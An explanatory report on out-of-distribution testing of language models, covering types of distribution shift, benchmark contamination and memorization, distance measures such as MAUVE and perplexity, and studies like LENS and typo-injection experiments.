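# Testing language models out of distribution: adversarial, later and cross-domain inputs, and the role of memorization

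## What out-of-distribution testing is and the three kinds of shift

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next, and people use it to answer questions, sort documents or write code. Developers judge it mostly by its scores on test sets. Out-of-distribution (OOD) testing uses test items that come from a different source than the training data or were produced by a different process. These items may be inputs altered to cause errors, text written after the training data, or text from another subject, genre or group of users.

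In statistics, the distribution of a process that produces texts, such as customers posting reviews on a website, describes which texts it can produce and how likely each one is. Test items are in-distribution when they come from the same source as the training data, by the same process. But a modern language model has several sets of training data: the vast pretraining corpus, the smaller fine-tuning sets and, in a looser sense, the worked examples a user puts in the prompt. A tester has to name one of these as the reference distribution, the data from which the test departs. When a model has trained on much of the web, it is hard to say what is out of distribution.

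### What a random split leaves out

For decades, language researchers usually tested a model by collecting one dataset, shuffling it, training the model on most of it and testing on the rest. Because the split is random, the held-out part is in-distribution. A good score shows that the model can handle more text of the same kind, but not whether it can handle text from anywhere else.

When researchers split a dataset by shuffling individual sentences, sentences from the same document end up in both the training and test sets, which inflates test scores. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) lists this problem among the reasons why comparisons between models and people mislead. Near-duplicates across the two sets have the same effect. Larson and Shah (2026) explain in *Splytters* that a model can then score well by interpolating between training examples that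 resemble the test examples.

In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) measured how far off estimates from random splits are. For seven language tasks, they compared the score on a random split with the score on a fresh sample from a similar source, such as news from another agency or headlines from a later year. The score on the random split was better in all seven. The widest gap was in detecting whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. On that task, a classifier built on BERT, an early language model, made 81% fewer errors than random guessing on the random split, but 45% fewer on sentences from a new collection of books. The gap was small for tagging parts of speech (0.962 against 0.927), but it was enough to change which of two versions of the tagger scored higher. Removing one layer lowered the tagger's score on the random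 split to 0.952 but raised its score on the new text to 0.930.

These systems are small and years old, so the sizes of the gaps probably do not carry over to current models. The reversed ranking is more worrying for anyone choosing between two models.

One remedy is to divide the dataset unevenly on purpose, and Larson and Shah's software library offers many ways to do this. Their results show that unfamiliar inputs are not necessarily harder. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences marked positive or negative, a simple sentiment classifier reached 89.3% accuracy on a random split. When the test part consisted of the sentences farthest from the dataset's centre, accuracy fell by 29.1 points. Another method produced two parts so different that a second classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly, yet the sentiment classifier's accuracy did not fall. The parts differed in sentence length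 (7 words against 15 on average), which hardly affected the sentiment classifier. Larson and Shah call the uneven divisions "adversarial splits", a confusing name here because the splits only rearrange existing sentences without altering them.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

Write x for an input and y for the right answer to it. Then p(x) is how often each input turns up, and p(y|x) is how probable each answer is once the input is given. Together they fix the whole distribution:

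p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

A test can depart from the training data in either factor. With p for the training data and q for the test data:

- Covariate shift: q(x) ≠ p(x), but q(y|x) = p(y|x). The inputs change and the right answer to any given input stays the same.
- Concept shift: q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x). The right answer to the same input changes.

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier trained on software reviews to tell praise from complaint. In those reviews "it doesn't run" is a complaint, so p(negative | "it doesn't run") is close to 1. Testing the classifier on reviews of children's games involves covariate shift: p(x) changes because the reviewers write about different things, but "it doesn't run" is still a complaint. Testing it on mascara reviews involves concept shift, because "it doesn't run" is now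 praise and the same input has the opposite label. Mascara reviews also contain many words that software reviewers never use, so in practice both p(x) and p(y | x), the probability of a label given the input, change. Hupkes and colleagues call this full shift.

An error means something different under covariate shift than under concept shift. Under covariate shift, the training data determine the right answer, so a model that gets it wrong has failed to generalize. Under concept shift, as Hupkes and colleagues observe, it is unclear what good behaviour would be. A classifier trained only on software reviews could not have learned that "it doesn't run" is praise for mascara. They suggest adding the missing information to the input. "Mascara review: it doesn't run" is a new input with one right answer, so the concept shift becomes a covariate shift. People do something similar when they describe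 a task in a prompt to a language model. Whether a test contains concept shift therefore depends partly on the tester, who may be marking the model on a question with no single right answer if the prompt omits the domain or the date.

Papers name these shifts inconsistently, so it is safer to check a paper's formula than to rely on its terms. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for what this report calls concept shift. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, use "label distribution shift" for a change in the overall mix of answers, for example when the test set contains more complaints. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, treat "concept shift" and "semantic shift" as the same thing, and their standard example is a category absent from training, such as a fox shown to a classifier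 trained only on cats and dogs.

Søgaard and colleagues doubt that covariate shift describes ordinary language data. If only p(x) changed, they reason, a suitably biased sample of the old data could imitate new data. They built test sets as unlike the training part as they could, but in four of the seven tasks the model still did better on these than on the fresh samples. This is stronger evidence against the imitation than against covariate shift itself, because new text may be of a kind that the old corpus lacked altogether. No reweighting of the corpus would then reproduce it, even if p(y|x) had not changed. The experiment does show that a tester cannot assume covariate shift without looking at the answers.

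### Adversarial, temporal and cross-domain tests

An adversarial test uses inputs that a person or a program chose or altered to make a model err, but for which a person can still tell the right answer. For the software classifier, such an input could be a misspelling like "it dosen't run" or a paraphrase like "good luck getting past the loading screen". These inputs are unusual, but p(y|x) stays the same as long as a person can still tell the right answer. A tester may also change an input's meaning so that the correct answer flips, then check whether the model's answer flips too. However, Li and colleagues concede that some automatic methods, which use the model's internal gradients to find damaging word swaps, can produce text that people would label differently from the original, in which case the test marks a correct answer as wrong.

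A temporal test compares a model's performance on text from the training period with its performance on text from another period, usually a later one. The inputs always change somewhat as new products, names and slang appear, and sometimes the correct answers change too. For example, "The battery lasts six hours" was once praise in a laptop review and is now a complaint, and the right answer to "Who is the prime minister?" depends on the day it is asked.

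In a cross-domain test, the topic, style or users change. Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a precise definition of a domain. Their examples include fiction, letters and telephone calls, as well as text in Standard American English versus African-American English. Labelling conventions may also change, which makes a drop in the score hard to interpret.

In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, on one dataset and tested it on others. Between three sets of reviews with the same two labels, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 9.3. They also tested natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A model trained on SNLI, which has three possible answers, scored 90.1% on SNLI but 67.5% on RTE, which has two.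 A model trained on RTE itself reached only 75.1% on RTE, so about two thirds of the fall would have occurred without any change of domain.

| Setting | What changes | Who makes the test items | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Single inputs, picked or altered to cause errors; the right answer stays determinable | A program or a person, often with access to the model's outputs | Attack success rate, sometimes with the number of tries |
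| Temporal | Vocabulary, events and names; sometimes the right answers | Ordinary writers outside the training period, or question writers who work from their text | The same score as on text from the training period, or the error in predicting the text |
| Cross-domain | Topic, style or users; sometimes the labelling conventions | Nobody specially: the items come from an existing source | The same score as in-distribution, usually accuracy, and the drop |

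The attack success rate, the one entry in the last column that differs from the rest, is the share of initially correct answers that an attack turns into errors. Li and colleagues explain that plain accuracy is meaningless here because an attacker keeps only the items the model failed on. Accuracy becomes useful again when the tester gives items made against one model to another model.

### How existing taxonomies divide the ground

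Li and colleagues bring together three fields whose researchers had mostly ignored one another: adversarial robustness, domain generalization and the study of dataset bias. A dataset bias is a pattern that predicts the answer in one dataset and nowhere else. For example, annotators who had to write contradictions for an inference dataset often negated the given sentence, so models learned that "no" and "never" signal a contradiction. Researchers then build test sets in which the pattern fails. According to Li and colleagues, all three fields study covariate shift. They treat a text edited by an attacker as a sample from a new distribution close to the original one, and the edits as small domain shifts.

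This unification may be slightly too simple. Besides the gradient-based attacks already mentioned, they name a paraphrase dataset whose makers rebalanced the labels, which also changes the mix of answers. The scheme also has no separate category for shift over time. In the three-way division used here, a test set built to defeat a dataset bias counts as adversarial, because someone chose its items to make models err.

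Hupkes and colleagues do not sort tests into boxes at all. They describe each experiment along five axes:

- the motivation, which may be practical, cognitive, a matter of fairness, or the plain question whether the model learned the task;
- the type of generalization, for instance to new domains, new languages or new combinations of known parts;
- the type of shift, with covariate, label and full shift as the main values;
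- the source of the shift, from natural differences between corpora to data that is wholly artificial;
- the locus, which says between which stages the shift occurs, such as pretraining and test, or fine-tuning and test.

The journal version, *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (2023), classifies over 700 experiments this way. Under this taxonomy, the mascara test would be a practical, cross-domain test with a full shift that comes from a natural source and has its locus between training and test.

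The three settings in the table fall on two of these axes. Later inputs are a kind of domain shift, on the axis for types of generalization, while adversarial inputs belong to the source axis, under "generated shifts". A test can therefore be both later and adversarial, for example if it adds misspellings to news published after the model was trained. The scheme also includes "assumed shift", for studies whose authors claim, without checking, that the training and test data differ, often because the training data is secret. Much testing of commercial models is in this category.

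Arora and colleagues instead classify shifts by which features of the input change. They assume that any text has semantic features, which are relevant to its label, and background features, which have the same distribution whatever the label is. Film reviews and book reviews share semantic features ("best", "beautifully") but differ in background features ("movie", "book"), so moving from one to the other is a background shift. A semantic shift occurs when, for example, a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers and has no category for it.

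The distinction between background and semantic shift helps predict which method of detecting unfamiliar inputs will work better. Arora and colleagues compared a method based on a classifier's confidence with one based on the probability a language model assigns to the text. The probability method did better on nearly all the background shifts, and the confidence method did better on the semantic ones. But the distinction assumes that features separate neatly into background and semantic ones, which is a strong assumption. For example, "it doesn't run" conveys sentiment in both software and mascara reviews, but it is a complaint about software and praise for mascara. Both of Arora and colleagues' categories describe changes in which features appear, so neither covers a feature that still appears but changes its meaning.

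The schemes disagree even about typos. Arora and colleagues count spelling errors as a background shift, because they have no bearing on the answer. Li and colleagues count them as a semantic shift, because the model may never have met the misspelt word. They also class typos as adversarial attacks, whereas *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) includes typos in its test of out-of-distribution robustness and treats adversarial robustness as a separate item.

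Most writers count adversarial inputs as out-of-distribution (OOD). Arora and colleagues list being adversarial as one reason an example can be OOD, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) mentions adversarial input alongside domain shifts and rare cases. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) goes further and treats typos, changes of style and jailbreak prompts (requests designed to get round a model's safety training) as forms of the same phenomenon. Some hesitate to include adversarial inputs because work on them began with tiny worst-case changes to images, and a picture with a few imperceptibly altered pixels hardly seems to come from a different distribution.

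The platform *aiXamine* ran 121 models through 46 tests, including separate tests of adversarial and OOD robustness. The adversarial tests use altered versions of standard language tasks, while the OOD test rewrites sentiment texts in Shakespearean, biblical, tweet and other styles. GPT-5, the model with the best overall result, scored 71.6 on the adversarial side and 89.5 on the OOD side. This gap does not prove that attacks are harder than domain shifts, because the two tests use different tasks and restyling film reviews is a fairly mild shift. Across all models, the two scores correlate at 0.75, so either one accounts for slightly more than half of the variation in the other. The two kinds of robustness tend to go together, but not closely enough for a tester to measure only one.

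On the definition adopted here adversarial inputs do count, because a different process produced them. They still need their own score.

### Memorization, contamination and the knowledge cutoff

All of this assumes that the model has not trained on the test items. An item in the training data is not out-of-distribution, however unusual its subject. Contamination is the presence of test items, or near copies of them, in the training data. Memorization occurs when a model's output depends on the model having trained on a particular item or a near copy of it. Contamination does not guarantee memorization, because a model may train on an item once among billions and retain nothing usable from it.

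Researchers have to choose how closely a text must match a benchmark item to count as a near copy. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source models, searched the models' training data for any run of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that also occurs in a benchmark. It found matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any dataset. It also states that such a search will miss paraphrased or translated items.

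In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, which are training items that pose the same task in other words or supply the idea that solves it. About 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests, had at least one duplicate, as did every item of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs. This definition of a duplicate is broad, however. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which a large collection of code would be expected to contain.

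Temporal tests are appealing partly because they are a surer protection against memorization. They use text written after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains nothing, or almost nothing. A model cannot have memorized a text that did not exist when its training data ended.

Memorization is not sharply distinguished from ordinary learning either. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, describe it roughly as learning that involves little generalization, and acknowledge that nobody has drawn a clear line between the two. Spiesberger and colleagues produced a borderline case by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on reworded duplicates of half the items of a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half, and by about as much on the other half, whose items had no duplicates in the fine-tuning data. It stayed flat on a related benchmark, though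 the model was close to guessing there. The model had not memorized the items in the second half, but based on that weak control, its general reasoning had hardly improved either.

When testing a model, it helps to distinguish three things it may have retained from its training data. Suppose that data includes a furious review of an accounting program.

The model may have retained the text of the review, so that when given the opening, it continues word for word. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) defines memorization as this ability to reproduce training sequences.

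A model may have retained a fact, for instance that a program crashes on startup, and be able to state it in any wording. The strict definition of memorization does not cover this. *FictionalQA* (2025) tests for memorized text by asking a model to complete a document, and for learned facts by asking questions about what the document reports. Very often the models had learned the facts without being able to reproduce any of the documents.

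Or the model may have retained a method, in this case something like "if a product fails to do what such products do, call the review negative". Hartmann and colleagues list "ideas and algorithms" as memorized content, along with text and facts. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) cites several studies of mathematics and logic puzzles that found models relying on memorized solution templates. This is the most disputable of the three kinds of memorization, because people generally think that someone who has memorized long division has learned something.

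Shift can affect the three kinds of memorization differently. Verbatim recall depends on the wording staying the same, a remembered fact on the state of the world, and a remembered method on the form of the problem.

A correct answer alone does not show which of them was involved, or whether any was. Hartmann and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data mentions that A is a student of B and that B is a professor at university X. Asked where A studies, the model may answer correctly even if no sentence in that data states the answer. Researchers have developed formal measures of memorization to distinguish such cases, with varying success.

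## Choosing the reference distribution and measuring the distance from it

The same test items can be in-distribution for one set of training data and out-of-distribution for another, so a tester first has to choose which set to measure from.

Whether a test set of Shakespeare passages is OOD depends on the reference distribution. *At the Edge of Understanding* gave such passages to a small model trained only on short, simple stories, and for that model they are OOD. A model pretrained on much of the web was almost certainly trained on many copies of the plays, so the passages are in-distribution and it may have memorized some of them. If a company then fine-tunes this model on customer emails, the passages are far from the fine-tuning data. If a tester puts five passages with worked answers in the prompt and asks about a sixth, the sixth comes from the same source as the examples.

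A good score would show that the story model had generalized to a new style, but the web-trained model might only be reproducing text from its training data. For the fine-tuned model, a good score would show that training on emails had not destroyed an ability it had before.

The right reference distribution depends on what the tester wants to know. The fine-tuning data is the right reference for testing whether a customer-service model will cope with new customers. Testing whether a model can handle material it has never seen requires measuring distance from the pretraining data, which is much harder. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) avoids this difficulty by fixing a scope for a deployed system, such as banking questions, and counting everything outside it as OOD. The paper distinguishes far-OOD requests, which differ from the scope in both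 style and subject, from near-OOD requests, which resemble in-scope requests but ask for something else.

The format of a test can also differ from the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, yet fail when the goals or the form of the interaction change. It counts the scoring rule as part of the test distribution. Similarity between two sets of texts therefore does not rule out a shift in what the model has to do with them.

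### Why distance from pretraining data is hard to establish

Most developers do not publish their pretraining data, so outsiders cannot search it. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process both images and text, works around this by measuring its overlap with the training data of open models and extrapolating. It estimates with 95% confidence that at least 90% of open models share no more than 5% of their training data's content with its OOD images. It uses this estimate as part of its argument that the test is OOD for closed models too. The estimate is only weak evidence for that, because closed models may have trained on sources that no open model used, including licensed and private ones.

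Even when training data is published, it is hard to check in full because there is so much of it. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the data of the open model Olmo 3, covering only 1% of the pretraining data plus all the later training sets. Converting those 260 gigabytes of text into vectors took about two days on eight high-end processors. They found at least 49.5% of the test items of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in one of the later sets. Olmo's developers had run their own filter before reporting results on that benchmark, and have since corrected the error.

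### Word overlap, perplexity and classifiers

The easiest check is to look for word sequences that appear in both the training data and the test set. A common rule flags a test item if it shares a run of 13 words or tokens with a training document. This catches copies but few rewordings, as Spiesberger and colleagues showed with semantic duplicates. A test set with low overlap is therefore not a copy of the training data, but it may still be in distribution.

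Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(token | preceding tokens) )

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If a model's perplexity is higher on the test set than on fresh text from the reference distribution, this suggests a shift. But very different texts can have the same perplexity. In *MAUVE*, Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) generated text whose first 15% was random tokens and chose the rest so that the overall perplexity matched that of human writing. The text was very low quality, but its perplexity differed from the human figure by only 0.05, compared with 19.3 for ordinary samples from the same kind of model, which read far better.

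Perplexity also mixes up two things: how unusual a text is for the chosen reference and how hard it is to predict for any model. A list of serial numbers is perplexing even to a model trained on such lists. The likelihood ratio, which Shaheen and Mendelson use as their baseline, corrects for this by comparing a model fine-tuned on the reference data with the same model before fine-tuning:

log p(text | fine-tuned model) − log p(text | base model)

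One way to measure how far a text is from the fine-tuning data is to take the log of the ratio between its probability under the fine-tuned model and its probability under the original model. If fine-tuning made the text much more probable, the text resembles the fine-tuning data. Text that is about equally probable under both models gets a value near zero, whether it is easy or hard to predict. The ratio measures distance from the fine-tuning data only, and computing it requires token probabilities from both models.

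Another approach is to train a classifier to tell the reference set from the test set and evaluate it on texts held out from both. With equal numbers from each set, 50% accuracy means the classifier cannot distinguish them and 100% means it always can. If it gives a text probability c of coming from the reference set, then c/(1 − c) estimates how many times as common such texts are in the reference set as in the test set.

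However, a classifier will use any difference it can detect between the two sets, even one that hardly matters for the task, such as sentence length in Larson and Shah's film reviews. The tester also has to train a new classifier for every pair of sets. An accuracy near 50% may only mean that the classifier was too weak to tell the sets apart.

### MAUVE step by step

Embedding measures compare texts by meaning and structure instead of exact wording. A language model turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, such that similar texts get similar lists. Pillutla and colleagues designed the best-known of these measures, MAUVE, to compare machine-written text with human text, but it works for any two collections. With P for the reference set and Q for the test set, the steps are:

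1. Draw a sample of texts from each set, ideally several thousand.
2. Compute an embedding for every text.
3. Pool all the embeddings and group them into clusters of similar texts, usually one cluster for every ten texts in a sample.
4. Count what share of each set falls into each cluster. P and Q are now two histograms over the same clusters.
5. Mix the histograms in varying proportions, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ running from 0 to 1.
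6. For each mixture, compute how far P and Q each lie from R, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P|R) = Σ P(j) · log(P(j)/R(j)), summed over the clusters j.
7. Plot the points (exp(−c·KL(Q|R)), exp(−c·KL(P|R))) and take the area under the curve. The constant c only stretches the scale, and Pillutla and colleagues recommend 5.

The mixing is necessary because KL(P|Q) is infinite if any cluster contains texts from P and none from Q. Every mixture contains both P and Q, so the divergences stay finite. The final score is 1 if the histograms are identical and approaches 0 as they separate.

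The scale is far from linear. Suppose that a share s of each set falls into clusters that contain nothing from the other set, and that the two sets have identical proportions in the remaining clusters. When a = c·s is a whole number, the score is (a!)²/(2a)!. With c = 5, the score is 0.5 when one fifth of each set has no counterpart in the other, 0.05 when three fifths has none, and about 0.004 when the two sets have no cluster in common.

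The *MAUVE* software documentation advises using the scores only for comparisons under identical settings, because their absolute size depends on the settings. It also warns that small samples make the two sets look more alike than they are.

The choice of embedding matters more than the divergence formula. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, found that most language-model embeddings gave useful results, while versions without embeddings failed to show known differences in quality. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, concluded that MAUVE works because of the clustering and that older divergences do as well or better on the same clusters. They also showed that the divergence between two sets of texts is the divergence between their cluster histograms plus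 the divergence within the clusters, and that MAUVE leaves out the second part. Removing every "a" and "the" from the texts hardly changed the results. A tester studying shifts in spelling or grammar could therefore miss them.

Some blind spots come from how the embedding is computed. The standard MAUVE software uses the model's internal state at the last token, which may be why *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found MAUVE insensitive to errors at the beginning or in the middle of a text. Several popular embedding models cut off their input after 75 to 256 tokens, so a comparison of long documents covers only their openings (*ACTG-ARL*, 2025). The same paper found that weaker embedding models can inflate the score.

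A test item can also be close to a training text in embedding space without being contaminated. Spiesberger and colleagues took pairs of test items and training texts from the most similar 0.1% and had a language model judge whether they were semantic duplicates. Almost none were at the lower end of that range, and only 60 to 85% were even among pairs with a similarity above 0.8 (where 1 is the maximum). They also found that fine-tuning Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate texts nearest to a reasoning benchmark barely changed its accuracy.

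### The LENS study: distance and performance in real prompts

Few studies measure both how far a test set lies from the training data and how much worse a model does on it. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, did so with a procedure they call LENS. Their reference distribution is the fine-tuning data. The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of about a million messages that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for free access. Seegmiller and Preum kept the opening messages of 479,000 English conversations and divided them in three ways:

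- By time, into 12 equal parts, which they call months. A model trained on the data up to one month faces prompts from a later one.
- By user group, according to how early people started using the service and how many prompts they sent per day. Eight groups had enough data.
- By place, into nine cities, states and regions, among them California, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo.

Pairing training and test parts gave 192 settings: 64 for time, 56 for user groups and 72 for places. The settings shared 27 training sets. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned the base models Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3 8B on each training set, producing 81 models. Each training set held up to 10,000 prompts and the answers OpenAI's models had given.

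Each model was then compared with an "oracle", which was the same base model fine-tuned in the same way but on data from the same part as the test prompts. If the test prompts came from Tokyo, for example, the oracle was trained on other prompts from Tokyo and the other model on prompts from California. For each setting and base model, both models answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better or declared a tie. The last three columns below give the results for the model trained on a different part.

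| Split | MAUVE | Word overlap (BLEU) | Perplexity (rescaled) | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.010 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.008 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.019 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random samples | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.009 | – | – | – |

The average loss rate over all settings was 73%. (For user groups, Seegmiller and Preum give 88% in some passages and 87% in others.) A loss rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons a model loses, not a fall in accuracy. If the oracle's answers were slightly better every time, the other model would lose 100% of the comparisons while being nearly as useful. Ties count separately, so evenly matched models can have loss rates below 50%. In the time settings, the oracle won about 54% of the comparisons that had a winner, only a small advantage.

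MAUVE and BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, ranked the three splits in the same order, with places farthest apart and user groups closest. Perplexity hardly distinguished any of them from random samples. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that the models were pretrained on so much text that little in the prompts was hard to predict. They computed MAUVE from only 1,000 prompts per side, which probably makes all the scores too high, but the random samples provide a fair comparison.

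Distance predicted losses within a split but not between splits. In the split by time, similarity measured by MAUVE fell and losses rose as the gap between training and test months grew. In the split by place, prompts from Tokyo and California were unusually similar, with a MAUVE of 0.54, and the loss rate was 77% instead of the usual 88%. But the split by time had the same average MAUVE and a loss rate of 44%. The split by user group had the highest MAUVE, yet its loss rate was almost as high as that of the split by place.

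The experimental design partly explains the difference. In the time settings, the oracle trained on all data through the test month, so much of its data came from the same months as that of the model it was compared with. In the user-group and location settings, the two training sets shared no users or no locations, respectively. The loss rates for time therefore measure something different from those for the other two splits, and the table does not show that a change of users harms a model twice as much as the passage of time.

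Memorization may also have helped the oracles. Seegmiller and Preum removed repeated prompts and kept the oracle's training prompts out of the test. But in 90 pairs of prompts that they read, they found that heavy users often sent the same template with small changes, such as a request for a very short reply to a message. If a group contains such users, its oracle's training data would include near copies of some test prompts. The examples from Pennsylvania include two requests for scripts about college sport that could well come from one person, so the data for a place may partly reflect a few heavy users. A high loss rate could then result from the oracle's training on particular templates as well as the other model's failure to generalize. Removing near copies from the oracles' training data and repeating the comparison would show how much this matters.

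Using GPT-4o as the judge is another limitation. It had no reference answers and weighed qualities such as helpfulness, depth and creativity, so an oracle could win by matching the style that suits its group's prompts without being more correct. GPT-4o was instructed to ignore the order of the answers, but the order may still have affected its judgments. Matches between models trained on random samples would have given a baseline for the loss rates, but Seegmiller and Preum report a random baseline only for the distances.

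The models were also small by current standards. Losses were about as frequent at 14 billion parameters as at 7 billion, but this range is too narrow to predict how often they would occur in much larger models, which may depend less on a few thousand fine-tuning examples. The results are most relevant to companies that fine-tune a small model for a particular group of customers, which is the use Seegmiller and Preum have in mind.

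### Creating a shift of known size

A tester can train a model on data simple enough to know thoroughly and then introduce a change, instead of measuring an unknown distance. *At the Edge of Understanding* trained a model with 25 million parameters, built like the early language model GPT-2, on 650 million tokens of TinyStories, a corpus of short stories written by GPT-4 and presumably free of typos. The paper then added typos to a chosen percentage of the words in unseen stories by swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard or changing capitals. Each affected word got one typo and kept its length.

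The model read its text one character at a time. Most language models read words or pieces of words, so a typo can split a word into unfamiliar pieces and change the number of tokens. Reading by character prevents this, so the percentage of misspelt words can set the size of the shift without changing the correct reading of the story.

To see how the model reacted, the authors used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the model's internal state as a combination of a few active features out of several thousand. With a typo in every word, nearly 30% more features became active than with clean text. They also defined an "energy score" for each internal state x:

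energy = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ · log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x, and s is the median reconstruction error on the training data. The strength of feature i is zᵢ, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which that feature is active. The score is high when the autoencoder reconstructs the state badly or when rare features are strongly active.

The average score was 527.9 for training text, 558.0 for fairly modern poetry, 568.7 for stories with typos in half the words, and 600.4 for Shakespeare. When 80% of the words had typos, a simple threshold on the score correctly classified 99.8% of the altered texts and 97.7% of the clean ones.

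In the same test on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the average score rose from 771.8 on clean stories to 858.9 on stories with typos in 80% of the words. Scores are not comparable between models because each model has its own autoencoder, but the scores for clean and misspelt stories overlapped more in Llama than in the small model. The misspelt stories were thus less OOD for Llama, whose pretraining data came from the web and very likely included many typos.

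Even when the shift is known, different measures disagree about which texts are far away. Two measures older than the energy score are the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when the model is unsure what comes next, and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an internal state lies from the centre of the training data relative to the data's spread. With typos in 20% of the words, the energy score's correlations with these were 0.09 and −0.07 respectively. With typos in 80% of the words, the correlations rose to 0.43 and 0.66. For mild shifts, then, the choice of measure largely determines which items count as OOD. Fine-tuning the small model on texts with high energy scores taught it to handle typos better than fine-tuning on texts with low scores, which gives the energy score some practical support.

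Adding the same kind of typos to a public benchmark shows why a clean training set is useful. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, typos in 75% of the words of the questions lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o mini from 82.1% to 68.8%. On MMLU-CF, a version designed to be free of contamination, accuracy fell from 65.3% to 59.5%, less than half as many points. The paper reporting these results concludes that memorization cannot account for the whole effect, since accuracy also drops on the clean version. Still, one would expect a larger drop on the original if the model had partly relied on recognizing the exact wording of familiar questions. The two versions also contain different questions, so the comparison cannot settle how much of the drop is lost recall. There is little such doubt with TinyStories, because the researchers know all of the model's training data.

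The drawback is that the model is tiny and was trained only on simple stories, so its reaction to typos may be a poor guide to how a large model that has seen millions of them reacts. Researchers who train models only on old text, a method discussed later, accept a similar loss of realism so that they know what the training data could include.

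## Measuring memorization and predicting when it helps

Researchers test whether a model's correct answer depends on its having trained on the question by prompting the model to continue a training text, comparing its scores on seen and unseen questions, or retraining it without the question. Retraining comes closest to the definition of memorization used here, but it takes by far the most compute.

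### Prompting for a verbatim continuation

Extraction means recovering training text from a model. A tester prompts the model with the opening of a document it may have trained on, then compares its output with the real continuation. An exact match over a long passage counts as verbatim memorization. The tester needs only a candidate text and the ability to prompt the model.

Someone who can also see token probabilities can score memorization on a graded scale. *Memory Dial* (Zhang and Emami, 2026) gave models 32 tokens of a sequence and computed the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the next 16, which is 16 times the logarithm of their perplexity. A lower NLL means the model gave the true continuation a higher probability.

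Both versions can mistake predictable text for memorized text. Any competent model can continue "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" without depending on a particular document. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, point out that extraction mostly finds strings that are common in the training data. Zhang and Emami report that in a small model, the average NLL was 36.8 for sequences of rare words and 32.4 for sequences of common ones, and conclude that frequent sequences are easier to memorize. But common words are easier to predict even in a text the model has never trained on, so the difference need not come from memorization.

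Extraction also misses much memorization. A model may recall the answer to a benchmark question without being able to recite the question, as with the facts in *FictionalQA*. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that memorization did not contribute to a score.

### Comparing seen with unseen items

Testers can measure memorization by subtracting a model's score on items that were not in its training data from its score on items that were. This requires a reliable record of which items were in the training data, so researchers often add some test items to the data themselves.

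*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a precise meaning to the gap between a classifier's accuracy on seen and unseen items. If both sets of items come from the same distribution, the expected gap equals the average amount by which training on an example improves the prediction for that same example. If the unseen items come from a later period or another domain, the gap also includes the effect of the shift, which makes score drops after a knowledge cutoff harder to interpret.

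The gap can also be too small. In Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment with reworded duplicates, accuracy rose about equally on both halves of the benchmark, so comparing them would have missed almost all of the inflation. Because the gap is an average, ten points could mean that the model has memorized a tenth of the items completely or all of them slightly.

### Retraining without the item

Counterfactual memorization is the expected score on an item with it in the training data, minus the expected score without it:

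mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S]

S is a random subset of the available data, A is the training procedure, and M is the score of the resulting model on item x. Suppose that models trained on a question answer it correctly with probability 0.9 on average, and models trained without it do so with probability 0.3. Counterfactual memorization is then 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If the models trained without the question also reach 0.9, it is zero, because they did not need to train on the question to answer it.

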